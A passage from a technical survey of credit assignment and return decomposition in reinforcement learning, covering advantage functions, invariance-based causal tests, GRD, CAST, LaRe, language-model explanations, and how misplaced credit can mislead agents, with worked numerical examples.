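Mixing episodes from different policies therefore breaks the link between location and key, which exists within one policy, but creates the link between circle and success, which exists only across policies. A large replay buffer mixes policies in this way, so it can prevent the first error but cause the second.

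The experiments test which variables a policy ignores and include no credit models. But a return predictor trained on the corridor episodes could take the same shortcut and forecast success for any agent near the door. It would then reward an agent for arriving there empty-handed.

### What the advantage function changes

In a follow-up, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that subtracting a value estimate from the return weakens these habits. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO multiply each change to the policy by a measure of how good the action was. That measure can be the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ or the advantage, and Suau computes the advantage with a value function that uses only the reduced representation:

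$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = \big(1-P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs that look the same under $\Phi$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other pairs. The more common a pair is, the closer the first factor is to zero.

Suau works this out for a corridor in which the agent can see whether it has the key but may learn to use only its location. Next to the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

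| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key near the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With action values, every successful visit fully reinforces moving right, and a visit without the key has no effect because its value is 0. With advantages, the common successful visits soon have almost no effect, while a rare visit without the key strongly discourages moving right.

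Subtracting the value does not change the average update, so it helps only because batches are finite. A batch may contain only visits with the key, and large updates from such a batch can teach the network to ignore the key. In all three grid worlds, agents trained with advantages did well in both the training and evaluation versions, while those trained with action values did poorly in evaluation. Larger batches helped agents trained with action values in two tasks but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

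PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to most implementations normalising the advantages in each batch, which means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Agents trained with this step did fail the corridor evaluation. In a batch of moves made next to the door with the key, under the best policy in the table, normalising would turn 0.006 into about 0.33 and so restore most of the push toward the habit.

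Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation. The experiments use the same three tasks as before, which were built to expose policy confounding, and the formula requires action values estimated at least partly from actual returns. Advantages also cannot correct a wrong reward. If the credit model gives a reward of 0.48 for turning in a circle and the agent does so with probability $p$, the advantage of circling is $0.48(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ that is only 0.048, but it still encourages the agent to circle.

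### Keeping only what holds under every policy

Testing for invariance is one way to detect the false credit itself. If an event causes success, the relationship between them should stay the same when other conditions change, whereas a correlation created by those conditions should shift. A credit model could therefore compare policies, levels or environments and keep only the events that predict the return in the same way across all of them.

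Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that in every environment $e$ the outcome follows

$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma+\varepsilon^e,$$

where the coefficients $\gamma$ are nonzero only for a set of causal variables, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those variables. The procedure tests every subset of the candidate variables to see whether one such rule fits all environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the assumption holds and each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the result contains no false cause with probability at least 95%.

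The two policies can serve as the two environments. Suppose that success requires a key from the first room and that the door always opens for an agent with the key. The early policy must then take the key in 20% of its episodes and the later one in 80%. Because success is a yes-or-no outcome here, the test compares success rates:

| Events used | Success under the early policy | Success under the later policy | Same rule? |
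|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | No |
| Circle | 20% with or without it | 80% with or without it | No |
| Key | 100% with it, 0% without | 100% with it, 0% without | Yes |
| Key and circle | Depends only on the key | Depends only on the key | Yes |

The key is the only event in both passing subsets, so it gets the credit. Ordinary least squares would give the same answer if the data recorded the key. But if the key is missing from the data, a pooled fit assigns 0.48 to the circle, while the invariance test rejects every subset and identifies no cause.

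Testing every subset becomes impractical for long episodes, because even 20 candidate events have more than a million subsets. The procedure also needs named variables, which an agent that learns from images may not have. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead train a representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e,$$

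where $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. The condition means that no environment would have a lower error if it had its own predictor on the same representation. A representation containing only the circle fails, because the best forecast from it is 0.2 under the early policy and 0.8 under the later one.

This problem is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

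$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ makes the forecast directly, and the penalty measures whether multiplying that forecast by a number other than 1 would reduce the error in any single environment. The pooled fit forecasts 0.74 with the circle and 0.26 without it. The best multiplier for these forecasts is about 0.53 under the early policy and 1.11 under the later one, so the model incurs a penalty. A forecast of 1 with the key and 0 without it needs no rescaling under either policy.

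In synthetic tests with three training environments, this method estimated the causal weights more accurately than pooled fitting or the procedure of Peters and colleagues, which often left out real causes. But the penalty is a much weaker test than the original condition. If the circle is the model's only input, no useful forecast is truly invariant, yet two forecasts have zero penalty. One is 0 in every episode, and the other is about 0.20 without the circle and −0.02 with it. The second fits slightly better, so training with a very large $\lambda$ selects it, and the useless circle receives a credit of about −0.21.

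*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) traces failures of this kind to differences between the full objective and its practical form. Even on simple problems, the practical form can generalise worse than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like one from ordinary training on other inputs. This predictor incurs almost no penalty but can fail in environments far from those used in training.

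### The variation that invariance needs

The procedure of Peters and colleagues cannot identify any causes from a single environment, and randomly splitting one data set does not create useful variation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems that requires more environments as the number of input variables grows, although two were often enough in their experiments.

The environments must also separate the competing events. If a lamp shines exactly when the agent has the key, under every policy and in every level, the key alone and the lamp alone both pass the test. Because these two explanations share no variable, the procedure credits neither. Suppose instead that the lamp works for 90% of key pickups in one set of levels and 50% in another, and that the agent takes the key half the time. Among episodes without the light, success is then 9% in the first set and 33%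 in the second. The lamp fails the test because of this difference, while the key still passes.

Peters and colleagues allow experimenters to split episodes by a variable that the outcome does not influence. The policy version qualifies because it is fixed before the episode begins. Episode length may not qualify, because success can end an episode early. Splitting by length could therefore create new correlations.

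The test can credit the wrong event when a hidden cause varies between environments. In the blue light example, suppose 50% of levels are easy in one set and 80% are easy in another. Success is 90% in lit levels and 30% in unlit ones in both sets, so the light passes the test. A model with no events fails because overall success is 60% in the first set and 78% in the second. The procedure therefore identifies the light as a cause. Its guarantee does not apply here because the environments differ in difficulty, which affects success directly and is missing from the data. Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases without such hidden variables.

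### Invariance-based credit as a proposal

No return-decomposition or step-reward method appears to use invariance across policies or levels to decide which steps deserve credit. The overview by Qu and colleagues lists approaches based on regression, sequence models, aligned demonstrations and causal modelling, but none based on invariance. The most direct way to use invariance would be to group episodes by policy version or level and add the penalty from Arjovsky and colleagues to the usual loss for fitting step rewards to returns.

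That version would not determine how to split credit between a key and a lamp that always occur together, because the penalty and the error both depend only on the sum of the step rewards.

The invariance test also favours direct causes, but when rewards are delayed, the early causes are the ones that need credit. In the two-policy example, the candidate events came only from the first room. Opening the door, if added as a candidate, passes the test alone, because it predicts success perfectly under both policies without any information about the key. The key alone also passes, and since the procedure credits only events found in every passing subset, it credits neither. If agents with the key fail to open the door more often under one policy than the other, the key alone fails the test. Every passing subset then contains the door, so all the credit goes to the end of the episode. To credit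 early causes, a credit model would have to apply the test to forecasts made at each step, using only events up to that step.

Even then, the test could reject a real cause whose value depends on what the agent does next. Suppose both policies take the key in half of their episodes, but the early policy then opens the door 20% of the time and the later one 80%. The key is necessary under both policies, but taking it adds 0.2 to the expected return under the early policy and 0.8 under the later one. A test that requires the same rule for both policies would reject the key.

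## Restricting credit to a learned causal structure

Invariance tests rule out events from a list of candidates. A credit model can instead learn a causal graph of which variables influence which others, and give credit only through variables linked to the reward. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called Generative Return Decomposition (GRD). It divides the state into dimensions, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and learns which of them affect a hidden reward at each step.

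### How GRD fits its masks

GRD assumes that every step has a reward $r_t$ that nobody observes, and that these rewards add up to the return:

$$r_t = g\big(C^{s\to r}\odot s_t,\; C^{a\to r}\odot a_t\big)+\varepsilon_t, \qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t .$$

The masks $C^{s\to r}$ and $C^{a\to r}$ are lists of zeros and ones. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero removes the corresponding dimension of the state or action from the input to the reward function $g$. Two further masks control which dimensions of the current state and action can affect each dimension of the next state.

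GRD learns a probability $P_e$ for every possible link, or edge, $e$ in the graph. During training it draws each mask entry at random with that probability, in a way that lets the fitting error adjust the probability. When it computes rewards for the agent, it keeps every edge whose probability is at least one half. It fits the masks, a reward network and a model of the environment's dynamics together by minimising

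$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\hat r_t\Big)^2\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log p(s_{i,t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\;+\;\sum_e \lambda_e\log P_e .$$

The first term is the usual least-squares loss for step rewards, with masked inputs. The second trains the dynamics model to predict each dimension of the next state. The third is a sparsity penalty. Since $\log P_e$ falls as $P_e$ approaches zero, minimising the loss favours removing edges from the graph.

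Suppose one dimension of the state is a random number on a display. Its edge to the reward starts at $P_e=0.5$, so the reward network receives the number about half the time. The number doesn't help predict returns, so the network learns to ignore it. The fitting error is then the same with or without the number, and only the penalty acts on the edge. With $\lambda_e=10^{-5}$, which Zhang and colleagues use in several tasks, lowering $P_e$ from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the loss by only about 0.00004, but no other term opposes the change. Once $P_e$ drops below 0.5, the reward model no longer receives the number.

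Now suppose the display shows the blue light that marks easy levels, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time instead of 30%. If half the levels are easy, using the light lowers the squared error by 0.09, which is over 2,000 times the gain from dropping its edge. GRD therefore keeps the light even though it doesn't cause success, because the penalty removes an input only when it does little to help prediction.

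GRD also restricts the policy's input to the state dimensions that have an edge to the reward and those that affect the reward through other dimensions. The paper's definition includes indirect effects through any number of steps, but its formula goes back only one step from the dimensions with an edge to the reward. Suppose the reward depends on an open door, opening the door depends on holding a key, and getting the key depends on a chest being unlocked. The formula keeps the door and the key but drops the chest, although the agent needs to know whether the chest is unlocked.

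### Which reward GRD tries to recover

The masks select state dimensions and are the same at every step, so they do not restrict which steps receive credit. If GRD keeps the dimension that records whether the agent holds the key, the reward network can still assign reward for holding the key at step 40, long after the pickup.

GRD also estimates the environment's own step rewards, whereas RUDDER rewards the agent when its expected return rises. In the key game without apple rewards, the only step reward is the reward of 5 for opening the door, so a perfect GRD model would reproduce the original delayed reward. GRD suits tasks in which the agent earns a reward at every step but observes only the total.

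### What the identifiability proof covers

Zhang and colleagues claim that the hidden rewards, the reward function, the dynamics and all the masks are *identifiable*, meaning that the observed data are enough to determine them. Their proposition requires full observation of states, actions and returns, and it rests on several assumptions about the causal graph:

- The global Markov condition holds. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others in the graph, those two are independent once the blocking variables are known.
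- The data are faithful to the graph, so they contain no independence that the graph does not imply. Two effects that happen to cancel exactly would violate this.
- There are no unobserved confounders and no causal effects between variables within the same time step of the state.
- The graph and the functions stay the same throughout, and the noise is independent and additive.

The proof writes the hidden reward as a weighted sum of features, $W^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)$, plus noise. Adding up the steps of an episode gives

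$$R = W^\top\zeta + \text{noise}, \qquad \zeta=\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

Zhang and colleagues then fit $W$ with a ridge penalty and obtain

$$W=(\lambda I+\zeta\zeta^\top)^{-1}\zeta R ,$$

where $\zeta$ and $R$ now collect all the episodes. Because this formula always gives one answer, they conclude that the data identify $W$.

We can test this conclusion on the key and lamp that always occur together. The formula is the same ridge estimate as before, so it again splits the credit equally between them, which is wrong whichever of the two earned the reward. The answer is unique only because of the penalty. Without it, the formula works only if the feature totals vary independently enough across episodes for $\zeta\zeta^\top$ to be invertible.

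The faithfulness assumption excludes this case. If the lamp is on exactly when the agent has taken the key, then the key adds no information about the reward once the state of the lamp is known. But the true graph has an edge from the key to the reward, so the data contain an independence that the graph does not imply. The proposition therefore does not apply to the key and the lamp, and it provides no way to divide the credit between them.

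The proof ends by relying on independence tests to recover the graph's edges. These tests cannot directly examine an edge into $r_t$, because $r_t$ is unobserved, so the edges that matter most for credit depend on the regression. *AdaCred* (Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) uses similar masks and assumptions, but its recorded data include the reward at every step, so it does not have to infer those rewards from a total.

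More exploration would not always restore the missing variation. In Key-to-Door, the game moves the player to the apple room after 15 steps, with or without the key. Taking the key and entering the apple room with it therefore happen in the same episodes under every policy. A reward of 1 for either event would produce the same returns, so a model cannot learn from returns alone which event the game rewards.

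### Locomotion results and the learned graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per task and a single reward at the end of each episode. They compared GRD with IRCR and two versions of randomized return decomposition, but not with RUDDER. GRD had the highest average score in all eight tasks. In HalfCheetah, it scored about 15,000 and the best competitor scored about 12,500. In Ant, the scores were about 6,500 and 6,000.

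Some of this advantage came from the restricted policy input rather than from better credit. When the policy received the whole state, scores were lower in every task. In three robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, GRD matched or outperformed randomized return decomposition.

The researchers also varied the sparsity penalty in Swimmer, where a jointed robot moves through a fluid. After a million steps, they found:

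| Weight on state-to-reward edges | State dimensions kept | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 | 25 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 | 102 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 | 94 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 | 90 |

A moderate penalty did best, but with only five runs, the difference between 220 and 262 is about as large as the uncertainty in either average. More importantly, the penalty changes the graph, and we can't tell from the score which graph is right. The Swimmer graph in the paper's appendix links every state dimension to the reward, whereas the best runs in the table kept only two thirds of those links.

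Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true graph for Swimmer, so they checked whether the learned edges looked reasonable. For example, the force applied at one joint affected the speeds of the parts attached to it. An experimenter could run a stricter check in a simulator by changing one dimension of the state at a time, recomputing the step reward, and comparing the dimensions that change the reward with the ones that GRD kept.

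Ant is closer to a test against known structure, because 84 of its 111 state dimensions are unused. After 10,000 steps, GRD had cut about 75% of the edges from the state to the reward, close to the 76% that are unused dimensions. By the end of training, the unused dimensions shown in the paper's plot had no edge to the reward. A few incorrect edges to unused dimensions of the next state remained, but they did not affect the agent.

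Zhang and colleagues also point out that all eight action dimensions kept their edges to the reward, which is correct because large actions reduce Ant's true reward. This is weak evidence because, according to the paper's list of settings, the penalty on those edges in Ant was zero, so nothing pushed GRD to remove them.

In the paper's one noise test, the researchers added random noise to Ant's unused dimensions after training and ran the finished policies. GRD's score did not change, while the other methods' scores fell. This confirms that GRD hid the unused dimensions from its policy, but it provides no evidence about credit, because the credit models never received the noise. Testing the credit would require a dimension that varies with success during training but has no effect on the reward.

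### Several agents with one team reward

Credit becomes harder to divide when several agents share a reward, because a model has to split the return between agents as well as steps. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the masks to this setting with a method called CAST. Each agent $n$ has a hidden individual reward that depends on its own action and on the state dimensions that its mask lets through:

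$$r^n_t=f^n(C^n\odot s_t,\,a^n_t,\,\varepsilon^n_t), \qquad R_t=\sum_{n} g^n(r^1_t,\dots,r^N_t).$$

Earlier methods assumed that the team reward $R_t$ is the sum of the individual rewards. CAST allows the functions $g^n$ to combine them nonlinearly. The paper's example is a team game in which a medic's support may be essential to the attackers' success, so adding up their separate contributions would misrepresent both.

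Zhang and colleagues claim that, in CAST, the data determine the masks exactly and the individual rewards up to a one-to-one transformation, such as a logarithm. This identifiability result assumes that the combination is invertible, meaning that the individual rewards can be worked out from the transformed ones. It also needs the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, so a medic and an attacker who always act together raise the same problem as the key and the lamp.

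According to a second proposition, training on the transformed rewards is equivalent to training on the true ones, provided the transformation is increasing. An increasing transformation preserves the order of single rewards but not, in general, the order of their totals. Suppose one policy yields rewards of 4 and 4 over two steps, and another yields 9 and 1. The true totals are 8 and 10, so the second policy is better. Taking the natural logarithm of each reward changes the totals to 2.77 and 2.20, so the agent would learn to prefer the first. The proposition therefore needs a further restriction on the transformation or the task.

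CAST, like GRD, learns causal relations by fitting a model to data under an assumed structure. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of small two-dimensional games, and on variants of it. They report state-of-the-art results and present visualisations of the learned graphs as evidence of interpretability. Their shorter conference abstract gives no scores, number of runs or measure of how well the learned graphs match a known graph.

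### Features chosen by a language model

LaRe, Qu and colleagues' method, also removes irrelevant inputs, but uses a language model to identify them. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and the meaning of each state dimension. It writes several candidate functions that turn a state and action into a few features, and combines them into an improved version. The system runs this code on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. Without that check, at most 40% of the functions ran in the four tasks for which the paper gives figures.

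The network that fits step rewards to the return then takes only these features as input. In the key game, GPT-4o might keep "holds the key" and "distance to the door" and leave out apples, so apples could not receive credit. But if GPT-4o included the number of apples as a sign of progress, the regression could still give them credit whenever they accompanied success.

Qu and colleagues prove tighter error bounds for a smaller set of features, assuming the features contain everything needed to compute the true reward. If GPT-4o leaves out something essential, the guarantee no longer holds. The bounds build on Efroni and colleagues' analysis and measure error the same way, so they are also barely affected by mistakes that cancel within every episode.

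In HumanoidStandup, where a simulated human has to stand up, the code reduced the inputs from 376 state dimensions to an average of 5.6 features. The average correlation between an input and the true step reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49. In a team task where predators chase prey, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.12. A high correlation suggests but does not establish that a feature affects the reward.

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on four locomotion tasks and six team tasks with up to 30 agents, using five seeds each. It outscored the other return-decomposition methods. Performance fell when they replaced GPT-4o's code with a learned method for compressing the state, which suggests that much of the gain came from the language model's knowledge of the tasks.

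In some tasks, agents trained with LaRe outscored agents trained on the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to features that the true reward leaves out, such as stability in HumanoidStandup. An agent trained on perfectly recovered step rewards should do about as well as one trained on the true ones, so where LaRe does better, its rewards probably differ from the true ones in a useful way. A high score therefore cannot establish that the credit is correct, and the experiments do not show whether each feature's credit would pass an intervention test.

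### Explanations as chains of events

Two proposals from October 2026 assign credit to events in an episode instead of to dimensions of the state. In the first, Explanatory World Models by Corcoll and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cites events as explanations and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The method drops events below a threshold, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and divides the reward accordingly. If an event that receives a share has its own explanation, the method passes the share further back, up to a fixed depth.

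If the language model assigns the key a weight of 0.9 and the apples a weight of 0.3 as causes of the door reward of 5, the key gets 3.75 and the apples get 1.25. The total is still 5, but the apples' share is spurious. A weight threshold of 0.4 would remove it. Because the language model does not train on the returns, more episodes will not correct its consistent mistakes.

The paper illustrates the chains with episodes from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and build tools. One return of 4 consists of 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. At depth 1, the method assigns the return to those three achievements. At depth 2, it also credits the table and the pickaxe that made them possible. Wood receives 1.6 to 1.8, more than its own reward of 0.5, because the model also counts it as a cause of later achievements.

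In the Crafter training experiments, Corcoll and colleagues moved all rewards to the end of the episode and used depth 1, so they did not test the longer chains. The method beat PPO in all eight combinations of discount factor and maximum episode length. Its score was about the same as LaRe's in episodes of up to 150 steps and about twice LaRe's in episodes of up to 1,000.

They also used WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, in which the true recipes are known. When the target needed two combinations, every method solved the task. When it needed three, Explanatory World Models scored nearly as well as a version that used the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned. This comparison of final scores suggests that most of the important explanations were right, but the paper does not report how often the cited events matched the true recipe. It also does not give the number of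 training runs for either game.

Tests on recommendation data suggest that the causal knowledge comes from what the language model already knows about the items. In a simulation built from MovieLens film ratings, with three seeds, the method outperformed even training on the simulator's reward for each film. Performance dropped when the researchers hid the film titles from Claude. In a similar test on short videos identified mainly by anonymous numbers, the method did worse than training on the reward for each video. In the MovieLens test, the language model also saw each film's average rating, which would help it guess which recommendations had earned the reward.

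Another experiment shows that a causal rule can raise scores without being correct. A simulated user leaves when recommended videos repeat the same tags too often. Corcoll and colleagues used the explanations to derive a rule that blocks any video sharing a tag with the last five. Over three seeds, this raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7. Extending the rule to the whole session raised it to 13.2, compared with 15.7 for the simulator's actual rule. They note that neither version exactly matched the true rule, and that the gains came from blocking videos, not from redistributing rewards.

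They also tested a streaming service's recommender by checking how often it reproduced recommendations in past records. It did so 3.75 times as often as the version without this training. The reward in that test was the number of later events that the language model linked to a recommendation. Those links could not be checked against a separate true return, so any false link added directly to the reward.

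### Testing what the agent controls

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (October 2026) contains the clearest example of recovering a known causal structure. Only the first decision matters in its watch-repair task, which has five state variables: whether the watch has been repaired, two counters for transport conditions, the brand, and the time.

The method measures how often each variable changes after each of the two possible actions. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are those rates, $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of steps with each action, and $\hat p$ the overall rate of change, the test statistic is

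$$z=\frac{|\rho_0-\rho_1|}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)(1/n_0+1/n_1)}} .$$

A variable is classed as controlled by the agent if $z$ is above 4. The method first applies this test after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. By then the agent has repaired the watch about 20 times, so that variable has changed in roughly 20 of 1,000 steps with the repair action and in none of the steps without it. This gives $z\approx4.5$, just above the threshold. The transport counters change equally often after either action, so they are classed as noise.

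The method labelled all five variables correctly in all 20 seeds. It learned these labels from the agent's own interactions, although the designer had already divided the state into five meaningful variables and specified two actions.

An agent can control a variable that has no effect on the return, such as a lamp it can switch on, and the lamp would also pass the test. The next stage guards against crediting the lamp. At each decision point, the agent tries both actions at random, at least 60 times each, and compares the average returns. If it chooses about the key and the lamp independently, the lamp's average effect will be close to zero. In effect, the agent runs the intervention test on itself, which is possible because the task has so few decisions.

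The method is faster than RUDDER partly because of this schedule. With four brands and two actions, the forced trials take at least 480 episodes. The paper counts a run as successful when 95% of the last 750 first decisions are correct, and reaching that level takes about 675 more episodes even if the agent makes no further mistakes. These add up to about 1,155 episodes. Of the 20 runs, 19 finished after 1,196 to 1,221 episodes, and the other took 7,757.

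The paper also applies the idea to AppWorld, a benchmark in which language-model agents complete tasks using simulated apps. The states there are text and the statistical test is no longer practical, so a rule written by the designer instead marks every tool call that changes something in an app. The method gives more weight to marked calls whose output is worded like the final output. A search that finds a crucial password would get only a small minimum weight because it changes nothing, while an unnecessary change might get much more.

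Each version had only one training run. At the last training step, 22 of 48 attempts (46%) succeeded with the marked calls and 17 of 48 (35%) succeeded without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper describes this result as a demonstration limited by computing resources and acknowledges that the designer's rule may fail when the important actions are not tool calls.

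## When misplaced credit changes what the agent should do

No method described so far removes all spurious credit, and the effect of the remaining errors on the agent depends on the design. In some designs, every policy keeps its true expected return however badly the model places the credit, so mistakes only slow learning. In others, the policy that collects the most credit can earn no reward in the game.

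### Why matching totals protect the agent

Suppose the redistributed rewards in every episode add up to the true return. Let $P^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces episode $\tau$. This probability depends on how the policy chooses actions and how the environment responds, and rewards affect neither. If $R_t(\tau)$ are the redistributed rewards and $R_{\text{ep}}(\tau)$ is the true return, then

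$$\sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\sum_t R_t(\tau) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\,R_{\text{ep}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the policy's expected redistributed reward and the right side is its expected true return. They are equal for every policy, so the best policies remain the best. The proof uses only the totals, so it doesn't matter which steps receive the rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes *return-equivalent* if they give every policy the same expected return. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if their expected returns also match for every episode. Return equivalence alone preserves the optimal policies, so a scheme may give some episodes too much reward and others too little, provided the errors average to zero under every policy.

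RUDDER's residual correction secures the stronger property. If $h_t$ is the credit at step $t$, the correction is

$$R_{\text{ep}} - \sum_t h_t .$$

The total is therefore $R_{\text{ep}}$, even if the model is completely wrong. When the credits are differences between forecasts, the correction is the true return minus the last forecast. For example, suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the last forecast is 0.9, the correction is 0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a failure.

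Misplaced credit still slows learning. Suppose apples are worthless in the key game, but the model assigns 1 to each, and the number of apples collected has a standard deviation of 3. The correction subtracts all of this credit after the agent has tried the door. If the agent succeeds at the door 80% of the time and earns 5 for each success, that reward has a variance of 4. The correction adds 9, raising the variance to 13. The agent then needs more than three times as many episodes to judge its actions at the door equally well, unless it subtracts a value estimate that accounts for the apples.

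Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used a version that spreads the correction evenly over all steps. The total is the same, but the reward at each step then depends partly on later events.

### Discounting weakens the correction

The proof counts every reward at full value, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume no discounting for their learning algorithms. With a discount factor below 1, a late correction no longer cancels early credit. If a worthless event earns 1 now and the correction takes 1 back nineteen steps later, the event is worth

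$$1 - 0.9^{19} \approx 0.86$$

at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is still worth 0.17.

This can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose its first action is either to press a useless button or to take a key that leads to a reward of 5 nineteen steps later. The model assigns 1 to the button and nothing to the key. Without discounting, the button is worth 0 and the key 5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the button is worth 0.86 and the key only 0.68. With the original rewards and the same discount factor, the key would still be better, by 0.68 to 0, so the button looks better only when misplaced credit is combined with discounting.

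An agent that can prolong the episode can weaken the correction further by delaying it. After 70 steps, the −1 reduces the agent's discounted return by less than 0.001. If training cuts the episode off before the correction arrives, the agent keeps all the credit.

A larger correction would preserve the discounted totals. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it would have to be −7.4 instead of −1 after 19 steps, and about −1,600 after 70 steps. But a single mistake by the model would then produce a very large final penalty. When episodes have a fixed end, training on the redistributed rewards without discounting is simpler.

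Discounting can also change the best policy before any redistribution takes place. In Trace-Back, a grid task designed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the agent makes 20 moves but only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 at the second move and 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other pair gives 50 at the second move and nothing later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the final 150 is worth only 22.5 at the second move, so the right pair's return from that point is −27.5, compared with 50 for the wrong pairs. A redistribution that moved the full 150 to the second move would make the agent prefer the right pair again. This would preserve the optimal policy of the undiscounted task but change that of the discounted one, so anyone claiming that a method preserves optimal policies has to specify which task they mean.

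### Agents that never see the correction

RUDDER's simplest learning rule ranks actions by the redistributed reward that directly follows them. The full value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \kappa(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the expected immediate reward and $\kappa$ is the expected sum of all later ones. For the useless button, $r$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is −1, so its value is 0. An agent that looks only at $r$ sees a profit of 1, even without discounting. Its ranking is reliable only if $\kappa$ is zero, as in an ideal redistribution, or at least equal for all actions in the same state.

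Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that their algorithms are also valid for non-optimal redistributions because the optimal policies do not change. This holds for an agent that counts all later rewards. But they also state that their simplest rule assumes an optimal redistribution, and preserving the total reward does not guarantee the same optimal policy for an agent that ignores part of that total. Their version that learns $\kappa$ avoids this problem if it learns $\kappa$ accurately.

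Temporal-difference learning counts later rewards, but it can miss the correction if the state leaves out part of the episode's history. Suppose the model assigns 1 to each worthless apple and the agent usually eats ten, but the final state doesn't show how many it ate. The value estimate for that state settles at the average correction, −10, whether the agent ate five apples or fifteen. Eating an extra apple then adds 1 immediately without lowering any later value estimate, so the agent learns that eating apples is rewarding. Monte Carlo learning avoids this error because it adds up the rewards the agent actually received. Including the running total of credit in the state would also avoid it.

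This difficulty can arise even when the redistribution is optimal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution generally cannot depend on the current state and action alone. It therefore breaks the Bellman equation, the relation between neighbouring values that temporal-difference learning relies on.

### When the fitted reward replaces the true one

When the agent trains on the fitted reward alone, as in randomized return decomposition and LaRe, the rewards in an episode add up to the true return only where the model fits well. The model may not fit well on the episodes that a new policy produces.

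In the key and lamp example, the redistributed rewards can add up to far more than the true return. Every successful episode in the original data contains the key and one press of the lamp's switch, so a model that assigns 0.5 to each event fits perfectly. Now suppose the room with the key and the lamp closes after ten steps. The agent has time either to fetch the key and press the switch once, or to press the switch ten times. The model assigns 0.5 to every press, so ten presses earn 5 while the true return is 0. Fetching the key and pressing once succeeds but earns only 1.

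Adding the credit to the true reward, as Synthetic Returns does, isn't enough here. With equal weights, ten presses still earn 5, while the key and one press earn 2 (1 in credit and 1 in true reward). The residual correction would subtract 5 after the ten presses, leaving 0.

A simple bound shows when a good fit on old episodes protects a new policy. Let $\varepsilon(\tau)$ be the model's total for an episode minus the true return, and let $P^D(\tau)$ be the probability of that episode in the training data. Then

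$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon(\tau)]\big| \le \max_\tau \frac{P^\pi(\tau)}{P^D(\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_D\big[|\varepsilon(\tau)|\big].$$

If the model is off by 0.01 on average, and the new policy makes no episode more than ten times as common as it was in the data, the policy's expected credit differs from its expected true return by at most 0.1. If the same limit holds for the best policy, the agent loses at most 0.2 in expected return by following the credit. The episode with ten presses never occurred in the data, so no such limit holds for a policy that produces it, and the bound does not apply.

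### What refitting can repair

If the model keeps learning, the ten presses quickly expose its mistake. It predicts a return of 5 for an episode that returned 0, a squared error of 25. With $N$ old successful episodes and $m$ new ones that contain ten presses and no key, the least-squares loss for key credit $x$ and lamp credit $y$ is

$$N(1-x-y)^2 + m(10y)^2 .$$

Both terms are zero only when $x=1$ and $y=0$, so without noise a single new episode is enough to find the correct credit. A ridge penalty leaves a small error. When $N$ is large, the lamp's credit is close to

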